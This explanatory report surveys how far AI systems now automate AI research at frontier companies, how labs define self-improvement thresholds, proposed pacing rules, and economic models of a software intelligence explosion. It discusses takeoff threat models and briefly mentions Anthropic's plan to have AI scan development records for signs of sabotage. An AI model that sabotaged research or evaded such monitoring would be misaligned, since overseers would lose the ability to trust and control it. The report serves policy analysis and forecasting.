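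On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the announcement in an amended prospectus for the company's sale of shares. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The threshold can also be met through full substitution, but that has not happened. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had put the previous model "well below" the company's researchers and engineers.

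Evidence from before the announcement suggests that the definition is exact enough to produce a number but not to settle a close case. In August Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw unpublished data, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. That is less than 2% below two, and nobody can measure a counterfactual rate of progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Relying on expectations means not having to wait for benchmark results, which arrive after the research is done, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts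 for future models from what METR could publish.

Anthropic's obligations are also less clear than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy lists plans, such as keeping comprehensive records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. It separately recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

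The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer working for each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. A model would meet the "Critical" threshold if it were a superhuman research scientist agent, or if it produced improvements as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

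OpenAI thus treats full automation and recursive self-improvement as the same thing. Its speed test is also much harder to meet than Anthropic's, since it requires five times the old pace rather than two. Its other sign, a "superhuman research-scientist", is hard to apply. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models are already superhuman at some research tasks, so OpenAI needs to say what would make such a scientist different. It adds that the system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not specified how it would respond to a Critical capability.

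The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. The first is that AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, though the framework gives no number for "substantially". The second is that a model could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one, and AI might be able to automate the easiest team's work years before it can automate the last team's.

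### Pacing, if-then rules and bans

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't need to specify exactly what should trigger a slowdown, because they were only asking for the tools to be ready. But the tools would be useless unless someone eventually specified a trigger, and people with very different policies in mind could all have signed the letter.

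The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, tried to make the request more specific. It found that the letter's claim that AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D has empirical support, while the letter's claims about the risks and the remedy rest more on qualitative argument. IFP proposes an if-then rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and compute into making existing AI more widely useful, or into research on safety and on society's defences.

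This has a political advantage because people who doubt that AI will ever cross the threshold give up little by agreeing to the rule, while those who expect it soon get a commitment in advance. However, IFP doesn't specify the thresholds or say whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability under development.

Redirecting compute may also be harder than it sounds. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The share of chips it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% the following week, but teams moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The compute stayed in much the same kind of research. A rule that covered only some automated research would need to specify where the freed chips may go, or companies could use them for similar research that the rule didn't cover.

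Most of IFP's 23 recommendations could begin before AI reaches any threshold. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and having companies report publicly on how far they have automated their research. IFP also wants a data centre that lets outsiders verify what its chips are doing, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and talks with China on joint guidelines. It chose measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research proved slow or harmless.

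Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to the magazine Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A list of traits is easier to enforce than a word like "superintelligence", but it may cover far more systems than the ones its drafters fear. Reason said in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

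Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, though it isn't necessarily clearer. If recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, the ban could cover the coding agents that wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. If it means AI that designs its successor with no human help, a company could avoid the ban by having one person approve each design. To work, a law would have to say how much human involvement is enough and what the person must understand about the design they approve.

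### Is "recursive self-improvement" the new "AGI"?

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticizes "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a bandwagon. OpenAI has written of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems, the Japanese firm Sakana AI has opened a laboratory named after it, and investors have put large sums into start-ups that promise it. The article describes true recursive self-improvement as distant, and many of the observers it cites distinguish sharply between agents that code on request and agents that manage the whole effort. Anthropic says of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the facts or only about what the term means, as also happened with "AGI".

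Recursive self-improvement is a process, so one can ask which parts of it are missing. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If it can't tell a good change from a bad one, Yang says, the process may stop after the first loop. Turing Post suggests testing whether the gains from one round of research make the next round more effective.

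That test is too easy to pass by itself. Engineers have used faster computers to design even faster ones for decades, but people don't usually call that recursive self-improvement, because the engineers did the designing. The test needs a second condition about how much of the work AI does, which CSET's ladder can supply. With both conditions, recursive self-improvement is more clearly defined than "AGI", because people mostly disagree about how much of one process AI has to carry out, while definitions of AGI differ on what to measure, such as paid work, mental faculties or the speed of learning. OpenAI's "early signs" and Anthropic's "not there yet" can both be right if OpenAI means that AI's engineering work speeds up development of the next model, and Anthropic means that people still choose what to build.

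## How much AI research AI does now

People at Anthropic still choose what to build, but they hand much more of the remaining work to the company's model, Claude, than they did at the start of 2026. In September the company introduced the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does.

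### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task and how much of the work AI handled. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation.

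The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed tracking the automation of AI research roughly as a US government database catalogues ordinary occupations. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI needs no people. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

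In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude gathered the evidence and gave the ratings, so the 26% is too high if Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution. The rise since February is more reliable, provided that Claude made similar errors for both months. But the scale may make the rise look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the 26% only once people do nothing but supervise, so a modest improvement in Claude could make many tasks qualify at about the same time. The tasks also come from a month when Claude was already doing much of the work, and may include jobs that staff took on only because they took little effort with AI. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures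 like this one.

A forecaster also can't work out the speed of research from the index. If the 26% took no human time and people did the other 74% as slowly as before, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time they spent on the other 74%, they would be 2.7 times as fast. Much of the speed-up could therefore come from work that Claude only helps with, and the index doesn't measure how much time Claude saves on that work.

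### Code output and working speed

Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported that, according to the company's later filing to sell shares, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

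Code output does not seem to track the speed of research. If it did, Anthropic's research would have become over five times faster from one quarter to the next. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting code, but no other evidence suggests a jump near that size. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

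One reason is that AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Some of the extra code is useful but would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic saved that time only if it would otherwise have had someone do the work.

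Writing code is also only one step in AI research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic hit this limit when Claude began producing more code than its staff could easily review. It now has Claude review every proposed change, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

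Asking people how much faster they work avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have done anyway, which should have excluded jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers in earlier METR research had overestimated how much AI helped them.

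METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey of how staff used its models. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

In late 2025, METR began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own work, and METR let them use AI on only some of them. They worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR believes these numbers are too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Some participants also left certain tasks out of the study. One admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

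The survey and the experiment also covered different people using different models, so the estimates of 4 and 1.2 could both be roughly right. METR's developers had the tools of late 2025, whereas Anthropic's staff had a much stronger model and worked at a company organised around using it. Still, the range between the estimates is wide, and the survey has a known upward bias while the experiment has a known downward one. The experiment will also be harder to repeat as AI improves, because fewer developers will agree to work without it.

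### Tests of research skill

AI is already far better than people at some well-defined research tasks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

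Choosing what to try is harder to test. In Anthropic's next-step test, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. At those rates, researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions before the model's suggestions won more than half the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence that models are improving than either score is that they choose better than researchers.

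The experiment in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two human researchers, has a similar limitation. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people usually work in a week. The comparison may be fair for a company that wants a quick answer and can run many agents at once, but it doesn't show that each agent had better ideas than the researchers.

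In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, Claude Opus 5 did as well as expert humans. But its tasks have answers that can be checked. Much of a senior researcher's work involves judging questions that nobody can settle for months, such as whether a line of research is worth a large share of the company's chips.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to that kind of work, and AI does much worse on it. Agents have to discover a new training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they have never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The early results used a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though they used chip time that cost thousands of dollars.

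This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. But the agents had a clear goal and a way to measure progress, which should have made the task easier than open-ended research. The results cover only one technique.

Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 and that neither met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so these tasks are only a rough guide to work at Anthropic, but they do involve gathering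 context and using several tools, which many benchmarks leave out.

To measure how long a task AI can handle, METR hires programmers to do a set of software tasks and times them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. One example, from the newsletter Understanding AI, is speeding up a program that simulates financial trades, a task that took programmers about eight hours.

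In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR could say only that Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, because its tasks could not measure much beyond that. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* described the resulting trend since 2024 as much faster. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

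By November 2026 METR was still having trouble keeping up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results, and the paper's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks cost more to create because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. A long horizon also shows only that AI can do self-contained software tasks half the time. The models that failed Epoch AI's employee standard came out months after Mythos Preview.

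### Has AI progress sped up?

If AI is speeding up research, new models should be improving faster than before. One way to check is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. IFP found that Anthropic's data suggested its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

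Anthropic was itself unsure that month. In its public risk report, it put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added in the private version that its central estimate was just below twofold. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on unreleased models, chips, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

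The estimate depends heavily on the method, as the figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
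| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the broader comparison understates what Anthropic's models can do.

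Unreleased models explain some of the disagreement with Epoch AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. A company can produce such a jump just by training a larger model. With the unreleased models included, the steeper trend continues after the jump and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models.

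Epoch AI's newer data also suggests a speed-up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, higher than the trend among reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted. One high score is weak evidence of a new trend, but it makes the August finding out of date.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the growth rate of the index's best score nearly doubled. The likely causes were reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. METR's comparison period starts the month before that change, so the recent doubling is measured against a pace that was already fast.

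METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR's reasons for crediting AI are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the cause much more than on the speed.

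The AI Futures Project took METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The extra 0.7 is roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

A twofold speed-up in progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

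1. AI improves through both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine as √(labour × compute), then with compute fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
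3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough total is a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits that total surprisingly well. But other estimates of the speed-up needed differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double progress. Anthropic had earlier said that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40-fold if its staff really were four times as productive. Twelvefold is more than enough by Redwood's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's, so the match with Cotra's number only modestly supports METR's conclusion.

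All these estimates rest mainly on benchmarks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark results may not reflect real-world automation. They propose directly measuring how much of the work AI does and the effects of this, including whether safety research keeps up.

Developers have also begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and doesn't rely on benchmarks. OpenAI released its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time at both companies, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Even if loss falls steadily, progress in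 what the finished models can do could be accelerating.

### How close AI research is to adequacy and parity

AI research reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people. METR's results allow a rough estimate of how much losing the AI would slow research at Anthropic. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, removing it would cut the pace by about 41%. The loss may be somewhat larger, because the easiest discoveries have already been made and researchers without AI might not even match their old pace. For Anthropic to be at parity, its AI would have to sustain nearly 60% of today's pace without any researchers.

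That seems unlikely on the current evidence. Claude does none of the measured work fully autonomously and usually does worse than researchers who are on the right track. The best agents achieved 15% of the gain from one human discovery. A company can rely heavily on AI, as Anthropic does, and still depend more on its people.

Adequacy is a much lower bar. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, describes it as the point where machines can "just barely" produce output alone. The index found no work at AL5, but that doesn't rule out adequacy, because the index records how Anthropic works today, and the company might supervise agents that could have made slow progress without it. Even 15% of a human discovery is some progress, and the agents in the safety experiment designed all of their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem in both cases. The published tests don't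 show whether agents could keep finding problems worth solving after they ran out of the ones people gave them.

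## Whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion

If agents did learn to find research problems as well as solve them, the result would be an intelligence explosion, according to an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Good thought this would "unquestionably" leave human intelligence far behind.

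The argument leaves out how much work each improvement takes. A machine might design its successor in one year, but the successor might need two years for the next step because the easy improvements have already been made. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even full automation of AI research need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of something else it needs.

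### The feedback loop

In modern versions of the argument, the machine only has to be good at AI research. Better software lets a company run more or cleverer automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Forethought, a research organisation, calls a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion because it would need no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after AI could do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that progress would immediately become much faster. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on whether the automated workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

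A number called r describes that race by counting how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts software quality as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI has become smarter or faster by an equally valuable amount.

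If one doubling of effort yields r doublings of software, then one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of effort. Cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time software doubles, and the amount of new work per doubling grows by the same factor. But if AI does all the research, the workforce doubles whenever the software does, and twice as many researchers finish the same work in half the time. So

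time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about a third as long as the first. When r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes more than 14 times as long as the first. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. For any r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. No real software can improve like that, so the formula must eventually fail, and much of the disagreement is about how soon.

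Automation could still be dangerous if r is below 1, because software could improve a lot before progress slowed. Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions are that software doubles in quality every three months with human researchers and that replacing them with AI makes progress eight times as fast. If r is 0.7, progress would return to the old pace after seven doublings, which would make the software 128 times as good. Those doublings would take less than eight months instead of 21. If r is 1.2, they would take less than two months, and progress would still be speeding up.

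In Davidson and Houlden's own formula, progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and doubling their number without adding chips less than doubles what they achieve. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a factor of about 0.3 at their median values. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.09 times as long when r is 0.7. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

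### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year while AI's efficiency at a fixed task grew about 2.5-fold. Staff therefore doubled 1.24 times a year and efficiency doubled 1.33 times, and dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including one by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho based on computer chess and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

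| Who made the estimate | Main data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Compute needed to run or train AI to a fixed standard | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
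| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI and computer science | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a range that lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. For instance, a count of one company's staff leaves out researchers elsewhere whose ideas the company uses.

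Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. They started from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised it to 4 for improvements developers make after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger and larger machines to invent algorithms for, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. The first adjustment rests on two kinds of evidence, one suggesting a factor of about 1.7 and the other 2.5. If they had used a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, the same steps would have ended at about 1.0.

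Tadepalli's estimate is no more certain. It pools four measurements of how fast efficiency grows, which, taken separately, would give values of r from about 0.1 to 1.4.

Using a single r also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, while the return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only draw on ranges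 chosen to span the published evidence.

By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they estimated in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. The newest models could therefore be approaching the 15% threshold even if the average over the past two years is below it.

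### Work that only people can do

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. If people still do part of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a 100-hour project 50-fold. The 90 hours shrink to 1.8, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 11.8 hours and runs about 8.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% infinitely fast, the project would run only 10 times as fast. If AI instead sped up 99% of the work 50-fold, the project would run about 34 times as fast.

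Anthropic thinks AI could bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never acquires good research taste. The company argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. People would spend their time setting direction, which is a few percent of the work. But if that were 5% of the work and people did it no faster than before, research could become at most 20 times as fast. That would be a very large speed-up, but it would compound only if the human share kept shrinking.

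Tadepalli's model allows for that. It also assumes that tasks can partly make up for one another. For example, running many experiments can compensate for choosing them less carefully. With 90% of tasks automated, this raises the ceiling on research output from tenfold under Amdahl's law to about 370-fold. Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can handle doubles. Progress can explode in this model even though the human share never reaches zero, because the share falls fast enough. The weak point is the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which project should get a company's chips may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

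### Chips for experiments

Automated researchers would need compute both to test their ideas and to run, and running them would take a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If labour can easily replace compute, a huge automated workforce could manage with few experiments, designed carefully and run at small scale. If the two are strong complements, most of that workforce would be idle without more compute.

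In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

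The two versions measure compute differently. The first counts raw computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more that it took up a growing share of their spending. This is what happens when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that hiring more researchers could not replace them.

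Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, although the second version is supposed to show how companies choose that number. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

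An elasticity slightly below 1 would still leave room for a large acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a CES function with ρ at −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83. If labour and compute have equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would then multiply the pace of software progress by at most 2^5, or about 30. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but anything near 30 times today's pace would transform AI before it slowed down. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's objection that if the inputs are complementary, an acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck. Epoch AI added that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

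Fixed compute could also make new algorithmic ideas less valuable. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Tadepalli describes a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. If future algorithms are similar, researchers whose compute has stopped growing will gain far less from them than past trends suggest. A more hopeful explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With compute fixed, they might look for different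 ones.

An AI company could find out much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and seeing how much progress each team makes. AI labour would make the trial cheaper. The company could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

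### Time to train the next model

Many improvements have no effect until a company trains a new model with them, which can take months. AI systems that discovered a better training method would not become better researchers themselves until that model was ready. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs. But a company can't use the same efficiency gain to get the full benefit in both speed and quality. If training becomes twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

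The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its AI Futures Model until 2026. The part of the model that covers takeoff starts when the leading company has an Automated Coder and follows progress to TED-AI, with AI's research taste improving along the way. The 2026 revision added an explicit simulation of the leading AI model's training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. One of the project's forecasters also suspected that real research has slow steps the model omits, and so set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of the simulations. The model also leaves out any help AI might give in designing or producing chips, which could make takeoff faster.

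The need to retrain models would probably slow an intelligence explosion less than a shortage of compute would. Developers can improve the tools an AI uses, or make it cheaper to run, without training a new model from scratch. When Davidson and Houlden modeled companies using some of their software progress to speed up training, the main conclusions still held.

### Ideas that become harder to find

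In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI researchers have likewise used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data, which they can do only once. The number r already includes this effect, so a forecaster who estimates r and then makes a further deduction because ideas are getting harder to find counts the effect twice.

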